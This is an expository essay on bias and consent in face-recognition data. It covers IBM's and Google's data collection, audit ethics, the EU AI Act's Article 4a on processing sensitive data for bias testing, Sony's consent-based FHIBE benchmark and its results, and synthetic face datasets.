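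IBM's good intentions do not seem enough to justify collecting nearly a million faces of private people. Researchers appear to have learned less about bias from those faces than Buolamwini and Gebru learned from 1,270 official portraits of politicians, because Buolamwini and Gebru had decided beforehand which error rates to compare.

### Google's face scans for gift cards

Google tried to fill the same gap by asking people directly. In 2019 it was developing the Pixel 4, a phone that would unlock by recognising its owner's face. That summer it confirmed that its teams were offering passers-by $5 gift cards for a face scan, and said it wanted the feature to work for as many people as possible.

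In October 2019 several people who had worked on the project through a staffing agency told the New York Daily News that managers had instructed them to seek out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and to play down or hide the fact that the phone was recording faces. Some workers had presented the scan as a game. Google said it had wanted a diverse sample so that the feature would be fair and secure for different skin tones. It said the alleged deception would have violated its rules for volunteer research, and it suspended the project while it investigated.

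If the accounts are accurate, people who signed a form did not give informed consent, because they didn't know what they were agreeing to. A $5 card also puts more pressure on somebody sleeping on the street than on an office worker. Asking people is better than scraping their pictures only if the person asking tells the truth and people can refuse without giving up much.

### How an audit can harm the people it is meant to protect

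Independent auditors face some of the same problems. *Saving Face* (2020), by Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and colleagues, examines the ethical risks of audits like the ones several of them had carried out. Collecting more faces from a badly served group improves the measurement but exposes the group's members to the privacy risks of being in another dataset. Sorting people into demographic groups can reinforce crude categories. If the auditor publishes the test pictures, companies can tune their software to them and strangers can download them, but if the auditor keeps them private, nobody else can check the result.

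Raji and colleagues also worry that a company can improve on the particular tasks and pictures an audit covers and then present its product as fair. The software might still perform badly at something else, or somebody might use it for a purpose that would be wrong at any accuracy. This is a reason for auditors to state precisely what they tested and to be willing to say that a product should not exist. It doesn't seem to be a reason to stop auditing, since without the 2018 audit the companies would have had less reason to improve.

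### Why companies often lack the data

Most companies that want to test for bias do not have ethnicity labels. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or close to it. Some had no access to personal data, while others worked where the law requires companies to collect demographic data and check for discrimination. US law requires mortgage lenders to ask applicants about race but generally forbids the question for most other loans.

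Legal departments were one of several obstacles to collecting demographic data. The interviewees also worried about how to define categories, whether customers could meaningfully consent, and whether a private company should be guessing anyone's race. Andrus and colleagues ask what companies should do about bias when they decide not to collect the data, and do not conclude that collection should simply become easier. Their sample cannot show how common each obstacle is, but it suggests that legal permission to collect the data would remove only one of them.

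### Being seen and being mis-seen

Alice Xiang, who worked on the interview study and later led the creation of a consent-based face dataset, gives the strongest argument for collecting more data. *Being 'Seen' vs. 'Mis-Seen'* (2022) separates the harm of being "seen", when a system collects and processes someone's face, from the harm of being "mis-seen", when it misidentifies or misjudges them. Privacy law concentrates on the first harm. If it keeps a minority's faces out of training and test data, the software that scans members of that minority may misidentify or misjudge them more often.

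Cameras on a police van can still scan someone who has never been in a training set, and a false match can lead to a wrongful stop or arrest. Xiang therefore treats privacy and fairness as competing interests of the same people, and looks for ways of collecting the data that serve both interests.

Her argument depends on the system being in use whatever the auditor does. People who want to stop the system from being used have less reason to accept her argument. The programmer Nabil Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, saw no reason to help the state recognise and watch Black people more reliably. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor quoted by Biometric Update, argues that errors hurt people but that better accuracy makes the technology more oppressive.

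The strength of this objection depends on which error an improvement removes. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the British police software missed Black subjects more often than White subjects at its stricter threshold. Closing that gap would identify about 40 more people in every thousand searches for Black people in the gallery, which would help the police and perhaps victims of crime, but not the people they are looking for. At the looser threshold, the software returned false candidates far more often for Black subjects. Closing that gap would protect innocent people in the gallery, which even someone who distrusts the police could welcome.

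If better training data reduces false matches for Black people, a police force can lower the match threshold to find more suspects, until false matches are as common as before. British police chiefs similarly accepted more false matches to find more suspects when they reversed their order for a stricter threshold. So an auditor who collects faces to protect a group needs some assurance about how the operator will set the threshold afterwards, beyond a promise of better accuracy.

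### Article 4a of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026 and in force three days later, added Article 4a to the AI Act. The article lets companies and public bodies process special category data without consent to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

Article 10(5) of the original act already gave such a permission, but only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop them or put them on the market. High-risk systems include most software that identifies people remotely by their faces. The new regulation deletes Article 10(5) and moves the permission to the act's general provisions, so the permission applies now, although the duty to examine training and test data for bias does not bind providers of face identification systems until 2 December 2027.

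Article 4a(1) covers providers of high-risk systems, who may process the data "to the extent strictly necessary" for their duties on bias. Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of those systems, meaning the organisations that use them, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. For them, the processing must be strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone has to meet the same six conditions:

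| Condition | Likely effect on an audit of face software |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | The company has to say why other pictures would not be enough |
| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes | The labels cannot become a product feature |
| Strict, documented access for authorised people bound to confidentiality | Few employees see the labels |
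| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | The company cannot publish a labelled benchmark |
| Deletion once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier | A later version of the software may need new labels |
| Records of why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do | A regulator can check the reasons afterwards |

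Article 4a(2) also says that it creates no obligation to look for bias. A company whose system is not high-risk may therefore collect sensitive data to test it for bias, or not test it at all.

The Commission's draft of November 2025 was looser, requiring only that the processing be "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for the rest. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor asked for strict necessity in both cases. CCBE (2026), which represents Europe's bar associations, also raised concerns about the change in wording. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the Parliament both restored the stricter standard.

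### The case for the article and the objections

The two data protection bodies supported the extension in principle, which carries some weight because they usually resist exceptions. They argue that no list of high-risk systems can be complete and that uncorrected bias can harm more people than the processing does. For example, the act does not class software that only confirms a claimed identity, such as phone unlocking, as high-risk. Developers now have a legal ground for testing whether a phone or banking app rejects dark-skinned customers more often. Tests on volunteers might miss the problem if the people who agree to take part differ from those who refuse. The law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026) calls the article "a narrow but viable pathway for bias testing".

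The European Disability Forum (EDF) objects in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* that people lose the right to refuse the use of their data. Organisations decide for themselves whether they need the data, and EDF doubts that anyone will check. It gives the example of sign language software, which needs recordings of signers' faces and bodies, and fears that companies will treat disabled people as "free raw material". The required records partly address this, but only if a regulator asks to see them, and the people concerned may never know they have grounds to complain.

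EDF cites Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, in support of its position, but the networks generally endorsed the extension. Their joint statement appears in College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), the Dutch human rights institute's submission to the senate. They asked for a strict necessity requirement, which the final text includes. They also distinguished between collecting sensitive data to audit a system and collecting it while developing one, and wanted any processing tied to concrete duties to prevent discrimination. The final text falls short on the last point, because most of the organisations it now covers have no duty under the act to test. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* similarly warns against making sensitive data a normal part of AI development.

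More than 80 children's organisations and experts asked the Parliament to exclude children's data from Article 4a altogether, in Eurochild's *Children’s Rights in the Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lawmakers did not do so, and 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain* calls the result a loophole in children's privacy. However, recognition software makes more false matches among the very young, and under an exclusion a developer could hardly have tested for this without parents' consent, because the embeddings in a recognition test are special category data, even though age is not. A rule limiting such tests to systems that will process children's faces might have been a better compromise.

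### Labelling a scraped dataset under Article 4a

Suppose a European company has scraped photographs of 100,000 people to train software that searches for suspects, and wants to add ethnicity labels to check for bias. As the provider of a high-risk system, it would rely on Article 4a(1).

The permission covers only detecting and correcting bias. It does not give the company a legal ground for scraping the pictures or for training a recognition product on them. The data protection bodies stress that all the GDPR's other conditions still apply, so the company would still need a ground under Article 6, and probably an exception under Article 9 for the embeddings. Without these, the labels would be lawful at most in theory, because the company should not be holding the face images.

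The company would then have to show strict necessity. A regulator would probably ask why it could not test volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory did. The company would have a reasonable answer if its software is meant to make one false match per million comparisons. The laboratory's 401 volunteers form about 80,000 pairs, far too few to measure such a rate. By comparison, 4,500 people in one ethnic group form about ten million pairs, which would produce around ten false matches. That could justify labels for several thousand people in each group, but not automatically for all 100,000. The company would still have to explain why it could not recruit several thousand volunteers per group.

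The company cannot ask the people in scraped pictures how they identify, so it would have to guess. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that the ban on processing special category data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so guessing does not avoid the ban. Wrong labels can also hide or even reverse a gap between groups, so a company that cannot show that its labels are accurate enough to measure the bias will struggle to call them strictly necessary for that purpose.

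If the company used a race classifier, it would also face the AI Act's ban on systems that sort individuals by race on the basis of their biometric data. The ban exempts the labelling of "lawfully acquired" biometric datasets, so the company would again have to defend the original scraping. Using human annotators would avoid the ban, but sending the faces to workers on an online platform, as IBM did, might break the condition that no other party has access. Employees could do the labelling under confidentiality agreements. The company would also have to delete the labels afterwards and could not publish them, so IBM could not have released the labels in Diversity in Faces under Article 4a.

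A company in this position would therefore probably fail, mainly because of how it got the photographs. A bank that lawfully holds its customers' pictures and wants to know whether its login software rejects some customers more often than others has a much better case. The article offers little to outside researchers who are neither providers nor deployers, so they would have to rely on consent or the GDPR's research exception. Outsiders carried out the 2018 audit that prompted IBM to build its dataset.

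## How face datasets are built with consent and what they show

Outside auditors can avoid most of these legal problems by asking people for their pictures. The most thorough attempt so far is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in November 2025. In building it, Xiang and colleagues tried to follow the literature's recommendations on consent, privacy and pay. Few other teams will have as much money or legal help, so FHIBE's remaining weaknesses probably come from the method and not from carelessness.

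### Earlier datasets with consent

Before FHIBE, consent for face datasets often did not cover AI use, or nobody documented what it covered. The Chicago Face Database, which psychologists published in 2015, contains standardised portraits for experiments. Its participants received $20 each, but Xiang and colleagues found no details of how the psychologists obtained consent. A volunteer who expects other volunteers to rate their portrait may not have agreed to its use in face recognition tests.

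Dollar Street collects photographs that show how people live at different incomes around the world. Its creators described how they asked for consent but did not name AI development as a purpose, and there is no sign that anyone agreed to the processing of biometric data.

Meta made the video dataset Casual Conversations to test AI for fairness, and released versions in 2021 and 2023. Most of the videos show people indoors, facing the camera, with only their head and shoulders in view, so they are better for testing phone unlocking than for testing a camera in a station hall.

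| | Casual Conversations 1 | Casual Conversations 2 | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Material | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | 10,318 photographs |
| Where | Five US cities | Seven countries | 81 countries or areas |
| Self-reported labels | Age, gender | Age, gender, language, disability, location | Age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and many others |
| Who judged skin tone | Trained annotators | Annotators | The people shown |
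| Visual diversity (Vendi score) | 28.7 | 41.9 | 69.6 |

The Vendi score estimates how many completely different pictures would give the same variety as the dataset. Scraped collections still score higher, from 86 to 151 for the three that Xiang and colleagues measured.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that only FHIBE has robust consent for AI evaluation. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, and missing documentation does not show that Meta told its participants too little.

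### Recommendations for collecting with consent

Six of FHIBE's creators had earlier described how they thought such a dataset should be built. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) advise creators to write a statement of purpose before they collect any data. Documentation written afterwards can be made to fit whatever data they happened to get. A journal could review the statement in advance, as some already do with plans for experiments.

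Fairness audits often use datasets made for other purposes. Andrews and colleagues cite a count of 28 computer vision datasets used in fairness research between 2014 and 2021, only eight of which had fairness as a goal. Seven of those eight contain images of people, all scraped from the web.

In their view, informed consent requires that people know enough about the project, understand what they read, and agree without pressure. For children and others who cannot protect themselves, they want both a guardian's consent and the person's own agreement, and the person's refusal should override the guardian's consent. They treat vulnerability as a matter of degree, so dataset creators should ask how much each participant's circumstances limit their choice.

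Participants also need a simple way to withdraw. Andrews and colleagues call FFHQ's opt-out hollow because the people in its Flickr portraits may not know about it. They mention two stronger arrangements, an online service where participants approve or refuse each new use and a board of participants that decides for everyone. Sony followed most of their other advice when it built FHIBE, but FHIBE's documentation describes neither arrangement.

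### Scoring datasets on fairness, privacy and regulation

Mittal and colleagues tried to measure how responsible a dataset is. They scored 60 datasets, 52 of faces and eight of chest X-rays, on three scales. The fairness score of a face dataset is

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{4} r_i v_i + l \qquad r_i = \frac{|s_i|}{|S_i|} \qquad v_i = -\frac{1}{\ln |s_i|}\sum_j p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}$$

The sum runs over sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age. For each attribute, $r_i$ is the share of groups on a fixed list that appear in the dataset, and $v_i$ measures how evenly the pictures are spread over the groups that appear. $v_i$ is the diversity formula IBM used for Diversity in Faces, divided by $\ln|s_i|$ so that its maximum is 1 for any number of groups. The last term, $l$, is 1 for self-reported labels, 0.67 for a classifier's labels and 0.33 for annotators' labels.

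Suppose 90% of a dataset's pictures are of men and 10% are of women. The pictures cover two of the three entries on the list for sex (male, female and other), so $r$ is 2/3. The evenness $v$ is 0.47, and the dataset gets 0.31 points for sex. With equal numbers of men and women, it would get 0.67.

The privacy score starts at 6 and loses a point for each kind of private information in the labels: names, sensitive attributes, accessories, identifying objects such as credit cards, locations and medical conditions. The regulation score gives one point each for ethics board approval, consent, and a way for people to have their data corrected or removed. To combine the scores, Mittal and colleagues divide each by its maximum and average the results.

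| Dataset | Fairness (of 5) | Privacy (of 6) | Regulation (of 3) | Combined (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations 1 | 1.56 | 5 | 3 | 0.71 |
| UTKFace, scraped faces with age, gender and ethnicity | 2.71 | 5 | 1 | 0.57 |
| FairFace | 2.54 | 5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Caltech 10K Web Faces, scraped faces without demographic labels | 0.00 | 6 | 0 | 0.33 |
| The politicians' portraits from Gender Shades | 1.33 | 4 | 0 | 0.31 |

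Most datasets scored poorly on fairness and regulation. The average fairness score was 0.96 out of 5, and 91% of the datasets scored 2 or less. On regulation, 89% scored 0 or 1. These results support the complaint that dataset creators rarely ask for consent or record who is in their pictures.

The ranking of individual datasets deserves less trust. Caltech 10K Web Faces gets full marks for privacy because the score is based only on labels, even though nobody asked the people pictured for consent. It therefore ranks above the far more useful Gender Shades portraits. Labels from a classifier get twice as many points as labels from people, on the grounds that a classifier is consistent, but it can be consistently wrong. The age list has ten groups from birth to 100, so a dataset that leaves out children because they cannot consent can cover at most seven.

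Three of the seven people who devised the scores work at Meta, whose dataset scored highest. Its lead comes mainly from its three points for regulation, which anyone can check against the documentation, so I would not give their affiliation much weight.

### How Sony recruited and paid people

Sony hired vendors that manage pools of crowdworkers. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the company compared ten candidates on price and worker diversity and searched for complaints and lawsuits against them. Six went on to a small trial, and four passed a final review of their security and privacy. Three eventually delivered pictures.

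An independent ethics board approved the project, and collection began in April 2023. The vendors needed Sony's approval for their advertisements. They could not reward people for recruiting others or offer any sign-up help beyond technical support, because Sony did not want participants to feel rushed past the consent form. The invitation had to state the pay and the risks, including that somebody might use the pictures for deepfakes or catfishing (posing as another person online).

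FHIBE's consent form covers the public release of participants' faces, bodies and biometric data, and the transfer of that data to countries with weaker privacy laws. If a picture showed two participants, both had to sign. The copyright owner signed a separate agreement.

Even professional vendors had trouble getting the paperwork right. Sony rejected 5,855 of the 28,703 pictures they delivered, about a fifth, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms.

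The people in the pictures had to receive at least the local minimum wage for the time the task took, and their median pay was 12 times that. Each could submit up to ten pictures, including old ones from any digital camera or phone released since 2011. This produced more varied clothes, places and lighting than a studio would have, but also made it easier to submit a picture of somebody else.

### Labels, bystanders and fraudulent uploads

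Sony asked participants to describe themselves. It asked for pronouns instead of gender or sex because people usually share their pronouns openly, whereas disclosing gender identity can put some of them at risk. It asked for ancestry by world region instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and some countries restrict collecting data on race. It also asked about height, weight, disability and pregnancy, but publishes those answers only as totals.

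FHIBE would lose privacy points under the scoring rules of Mittal and colleagues because its labels reveal ancestry, eyewear and the country where each picture was taken. It would probably score 3 out of 6, compared with 6 for the scraped Caltech collection.

Most labels are consistent, but those for skin tone are not. Xiang and colleagues compared the vendors' labels with those of in-house specialists on 500 pictures. Agreement on the position of the face was 0.98 out of 1. Agreement on apparent skin tone was 0.53 for one vendor and 0.48 for another, so vendor and specialists chose the same one of six tones about half the time. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) treats values above 0.75 as acceptable. FHIBE's results by skin tone are therefore less certain than those by pronouns or age.

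Sony removed bystanders from the pictures because they had not consented. Annotators marked bystanders, licence plates, bank cards and similar details, and an image generator filled the marked areas with invented background. Staff then checked every picture by eye. About 10% of the pictures had something removed. Tattoos and birthmarks can identify people even when their faces are blurred, so Sony did not use that simpler method. Xiang and colleagues tested four kinds of software on the pictures before and after the change and found no significant difference in the results.

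Fraud was a more serious problem. Someone could upload a stranger's picture and sign the consent form, making a scraped photograph look consented. Sony searched the web for copies of the pictures and looked for contradictions, such as a landmark in the wrong country. It removed 3,848 pictures of 1,718 people, about a quarter of those that had passed the earlier checks.

A specialist then searched more carefully for 400 of the 2,017 people who remained and found 14 online. At that rate, about 55 of the people the specialist did not check could also have pictures on the web. Some may have posted the pictures themselves, but others may never have heard of FHIBE. Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay made fraud more tempting, especially since vendors offered more for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people.

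### Withdrawal and the terms of use

Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony aims to process a withdrawal request within 30 days. It deletes the person's data, replaces their pictures where possible with similar ones of someone with the same pronouns, age group and ancestry, and publishes a new version of the dataset. It then emails everyone who downloaded the dataset and tells them to delete the old version. It will not keep anyone's data for more than 20 years.

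Sony's registration process is close to the supervision that Peng and colleagues recommended after studying retracted datasets. Sony knows each user's name, organisation and stated purpose, which Microsoft and Duke apparently did not. But it does not review requests, so anyone who registers an email address and accepts the terms gets the pictures immediately. Sony also cannot check whether a user has deleted a copy. Hutiri and Hoag also note that participants accepted that withdrawal does not affect software or publications others have already derived from their data.

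Users may not train models on FHIBE, except as tools for detecting or reducing bias. They also may not try to identify anyone or share the pictures. The ban on training protects the people shown and keeps the test fair, since a model trained on the pictures would do better on them.

The terms also forbid using FHIBE to evaluate software for law enforcement, immigration, emotion recognition or sorting people by biometric traits. This rules out some of the most important audits. The National Physical Laboratory could not have tested the British police software on FHIBE, and repeating Gender Shades on it would probably break the terms. Sony presumably wanted to avoid contributing to such systems, and participants may well prefer that, but the ban does not help people whom the police wrongly match.

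Sony keeps its list of users internal and does not track what they do with the dataset. Outsiders who want to know who uses it have to search published papers, as Harvey did for the scraped collections.

### Face detection and face verification

Xiang and colleagues first tested existing software on FHIBE. For face detection, they used MTCNN, a widely used older detector, and the newer RetinaFace. A detector draws a box around each face, and the test measures how much this box overlaps with one that an annotator drew. The score is the fraction of ten overlap thresholds that the box passes, from 50% to 95% in steps of five percentage points. For example, a box with 72% overlap passes five thresholds and scores 0.5. The table gives average scores.

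| Group | MTCNN | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|
| She/her | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| He/him | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Darkest skin (type VI) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Light skin (type II) | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Aged 60 or over | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| African ancestry | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Asian ancestry | 0.71 | 0.80 |

MTCNN's gaps by skin tone and ancestry nearly disappeared with RetinaFace, but the gap by age remained. Both detectors did slightly better on women than on men. Because FHIBE also records hairstyles, the team could trace part of RetinaFace's gender gap to bald men, whose faces are harder to outline.

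The gaps look much larger for combinations of traits. Xiang and colleagues compare the median scores of the worst and the best group:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{median of the worst group}}{\text{median of the best group}}$$

The largest value for MTCNN was 0.38, between men of 60 or over with brown skin and men under 30 with very light skin. This measure is coarse because a picture with one face can score only in tenths. Medians of 0.5 and 0.8 would give 0.38, and even the smallest possible difference between two high medians, 0.8 against 0.9, gives a gap of 0.11, which appears often in the results. The team required at least ten people per group and a strict significance test, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be chance.

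For face verification, Xiang and colleagues measured how many pairs of pictures of the same person each model accepted at a false match rate of one in 1,000:

| Group | People | FaceNet | ArcFace | CurricularFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She/her | 719 | 60% | 87% | 97% |
| He/him | 795 | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| Darkest skin (type VI) | 412 | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| Lightest skin (type I) | 69 | 60% | 83% | 94% |

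ArcFace wrongly rejected 13% of the pairs of photos showing the same woman and 2% of those showing the same man. The team traced the gap to women's hairstyles, which vary more from picture to picture. Having so many labels seems useful here, because a developer who knows the cause could make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces.

Hair may not fully explain the gap, because the team appears to have set a separate threshold for each group, a practice Linghu and colleagues criticise. If a model tends to give pairs of different women higher similarity scores than pairs of different men, as NIST's results suggest, women need a stricter threshold, which rejects more of their genuine matches. With one threshold for everyone, part of the gap would appear as false matches between women.

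The low figures for the lightest skin are surprising, since most audits find the opposite. They rest on 69 people and 3,000 pairs of strangers, only three of which are allowed to match at this rate, so a few unusual pairs can shift the threshold a lot. Hutiri and Hoag warn that some people who appear both in their own pictures and in a companion's have two identity numbers. They advise leaving pictures that show two people out of verification tests, because a pair of "strangers" could otherwise be one person.

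All three models were trained on scraped photos of faces, FaceNet on VGGFace2 and the other two on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. Only the people in the test photos had consented to the use of their images. Testing on images used with consent makes an audit more ethical but does not change how developers build the software.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Researchers can also use FHIBE to test models that connect pictures with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, picks the description that best fits a picture. Choosing among male, female, gender-neutral and unspecified descriptions, it picked an unspecified one such as "a photo of a person" with a probability of 0.69 for people who use he/him and 0.38 for people who use she/her. Xiang and colleagues interpret this as CLIP treating men as the default. CLIP also often misjudged the gender of people with unexpected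 hairstyles, such as men with long hair, and linked people of African or Asian ancestry with rural places.

BLIP-2, a model from 2023, answers questions about pictures in words. The team asked it why the person in each picture was likable, what their job was, and what crime they had been convicted of. A model should decline the last question because a photograph can't answer it, but BLIP-2 answered it for 36% of the pictures. It often said that a person was likable because she was a woman, and its answers about jobs included "prostitute" and "drug dealer". It used the wrong pronoun about five times as often for women as for men.

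An answer about convictions counted as toxic if it contained a word from a fixed list, such as "murder" or "theft". Such words are nearly unavoidable once the model accepts the question, so the important result is the difference between groups. Toxic answers were more common for men, people with darker skin, and people of African or Asian ancestry.

Neither model is close to current ones, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest. But the problem persists. *Melange* (2026) tests newer models on 126,400 generated pictures, and when the models give a biased answer, that answer matches the human stereotype about three-quarters of the time.

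### Who is missing and what a larger dataset would cost

Sony excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington, mainland China and countries under US sanctions from its consent-based dataset. The four states hold more than a quarter of the US population, and all have privacy laws that cover biometric data, so some of the Americans with the strongest legal protection are missing from the dataset. Sony's signed forms could in principle have satisfied the Illinois act, so the company was presumably avoiding the risk of a lawsuit.

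Participants also had to be adults and know English. NIST found more false matches among the very young, but FHIBE cannot be used to test whether a system has that problem because it includes only adults. Sony aimed for equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry but missed the target. Africa accounts for 44.7% of the pictures, Asia and Oceania for 40.6%, and Europe for only 4.4%, or about 450. The verification test includes only 57 people aged 60 or over.

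A dataset with many African and Asian faces fills a long-standing gap, but English speakers who do crowdwork are not typical of people on either continent. The most narrowly defined groups have a median of nine images, which is too few to support a conclusion about any one group.

FHIBE's pictures are also easier for models than those from a street camera, because people tend to submit photographs that show them centered and clearly visible. RetinaFace scored 0.74 for women and 0.69 for men on WIDER FACE, the scraped benchmark it was trained on, and did better on FHIBE, which was not in its training data. Error rates measured on FHIBE are therefore probably lower than they would be in surveillance.

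The collection cost about $308,500, or $10.75 for each picture the vendors delivered. Sony kept only 10,318 of these pictures, so each published one cost about $30. Quality checks, lawyers and the data platform cost another $450,000, which raises the total to about $74 per published picture, not counting the salaries of the 25 people who worked on the project at various times.

At $30 a picture, collecting 1.3 million images with consent, as many as Linghu and colleagues used for training, would cost about $39 million. A large technology company could afford this, but a university could not. Recruiting tens of thousands of people with dozens of pictures each might be harder than paying for the pictures. The price could fall, since later teams can reuse Sony's forms and procedures. However, Xiang and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to collect training data ethically at the necessary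 scale.

### Whether paid consent is free and informed

Andrews and colleagues themselves warn that payment can induce people in economic need to agree to things they would otherwise refuse. This concern applies to FHIBE, because 71.5% of its pictures come from lower-middle-income economies and the pay was high by local standards.

The average payment was $10.75 a picture, which also had to cover the vendors' own costs, so somebody who sent in six pictures would typically have received less than $65. That could still be a week's wages or more in some of these countries. Paying less would not have made the choice to take part any freer, and it would have given people worse terms for their pictures.

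Sony's best response to the concern that people may consent because they need the money is to let participants withdraw and keep their payment, which is rare among paid data projects. This helps only those who remember the project, can still reach Sony, and withdraw before many users have downloaded their pictures.

It is less certain that everyone understood what they signed. Participants took a short English test and had two attempts to answer at least two of three multiple-choice questions correctly. In the published example, they had to choose which of three options means the same as "significant". If all the questions are like this, someone who guessed every answer would pass within two attempts about 45% of the time. Passing an English test also doesn't show that someone understands what a face embedding is or what others could do with one.

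People also cannot foresee what software will do with a photograph in ten years. Hutiri and Hoag reply that the risks are comparable to those of posting pictures and personal information online. The comparison is fair for people who already have a public profile but weaker for others, and few social media users publish their ancestry, pronouns and skin tone in machine-readable form.

Participants cannot consent on behalf of others. Andrews and colleagues describe a study in which the people photographed had given informed consent, and the resulting model could tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. Critics objected because the Chinese authorities could use such a model against Uyghurs who had taken no part in the study. Sony's terms forbid this use of FHIBE, but a police force with its own photographs would have little need for FHIBE's 1,981 people to build such a model.

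## Whether synthetic or altered faces can replace real ones

At the price Sony paid for FHIBE, few developers could buy the million or more photographs needed to train a good recognition network. Two cheaper substitutes are synthetic faces, made with a generative model or computer graphics, and real photographs with the faces changed until nobody recognises them.

### How developers make synthetic faces

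Developers usually start by training a neural network, called a generator, on real faces so that it can produce similar ones. They then invent people, normally by choosing embeddings that lie far apart, and generate many images of each person with different poses, ages and lighting. Finally, they train a recognition network on these images, just as they would on scraped photographs.

In *SynthFaces* (October 2026), Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues described a dataset made this way and balanced by age, gender and race. They computed embeddings of about 50,000 real faces from FFHQ, two other picture collections and the internet, and used the FairFace classifier to estimate each person's age group, gender and race. They then trained a small network, ID-Flow, to generate new embeddings for a requested combination of these traits, such as an elderly Indian woman.

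If every embedding has length 1, all of them lie on the surface of a sphere. During training, ID-Flow starts at a random point $x_0$ and moves along the shortest arc to a real person's embedding $x_1$. With an angle $\theta$ between the two, the point a fraction $t$ of the way along is

$$x_t = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,x_0 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,x_1$$

The network receives $x_t$ and the labels and learns to predict which direction to move in. To create a synthetic person, the team picks a random point and follows the predicted directions. Ideally, the path ends among the embeddings of similar people but not on any of them.

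The team used an existing generator, Arc2Face, to make one portrait each of 28,000 invented people. Filters removed oddly coloured or stylised pictures, faces with visible defects or the wrong apparent traits, and near-duplicates, which left about 15,000 people. The team then used other generators to make 150,000 pictures of these people in everyday scenes, about ten per person. It also made a separate set of 500,000 portraits of 10,000 people for training face recognition.

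Computer graphics need far fewer real faces. Microsoft, which had earlier withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M, built DigiFace-1M from 3D scans of 511 people who had consented. Its software rendered 1.22 million pictures of 110,000 invented people by combining face shapes and skin textures with hair, clothes and accessories. A similar method costs about 7 cents a picture, by one estimate. However, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Real Faces*, a review of 25 synthetic datasets, that the faces look unnatural. A later project, Digi2Real, used Arc2Face to make DigiFace's people more realistic. This raised average accuracy on five standard tests from 83.5% to 88.1%, but Arc2Face had been trained on 42 million scraped pictures.

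### How well the trained networks recognise real people

The five tests ask whether two real photographs show the same person. Half of the pairs do, so guessing scores 50%.

| Training data | Type | Pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthFaces | Synthetic | 0.5 million | 76.4% |
| VFace10K | Synthetic | 0.5 million | 93.9% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real | 0.49 million | 94.8% |
| VFace300K | Synthetic | 12 million | 94.9% |
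| WebFace4M | Real | 4 million | 97.2% |

SynthFaces scored low even for a synthetic dataset. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute its score to an early stage of training and add that balanced data may lower overall accuracy. They compare it only with two other synthetic datasets, which scored 93.5% and 88.4%. The other rows of the table therefore come from Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*. The two teams trained different networks, which explains some of the difference but is very unlikely to explain 17 points.

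Wu and colleagues built the VFace datasets, the first synthetic pictures on which they trained more accurate models than on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of pictures of 10,575 people scraped from the film website IMDb. The smallest version that did so has 4 million pictures, about eight times as many as CASIA-WebFace, and tripling that number raised accuracy by only 0.05 points. Their best model made nearly twice as many errors as one trained on WebFace4M, another scraped collection (5.1% against 2.8%).

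Networks trained on synthetic faces also fail to tell identical twins apart. Only one of the synthetic datasets that Wu and colleagues tested did better than guessing on pairs of twins, at 50.15%, while the real datasets CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M reached 54.2% and 64.2%. They attribute this to developers requiring every new face to differ clearly from all the others, which leaves out siblings, parents and twins, so the network is never trained to tell relatives apart.

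This weakness also affects audits. The EU's AI Act lets companies use sensitive data to look for bias only if synthetic data would not be enough. A company could reasonably argue that synthetic faces made to look different from one another cannot show how often its software confuses real people who look alike.

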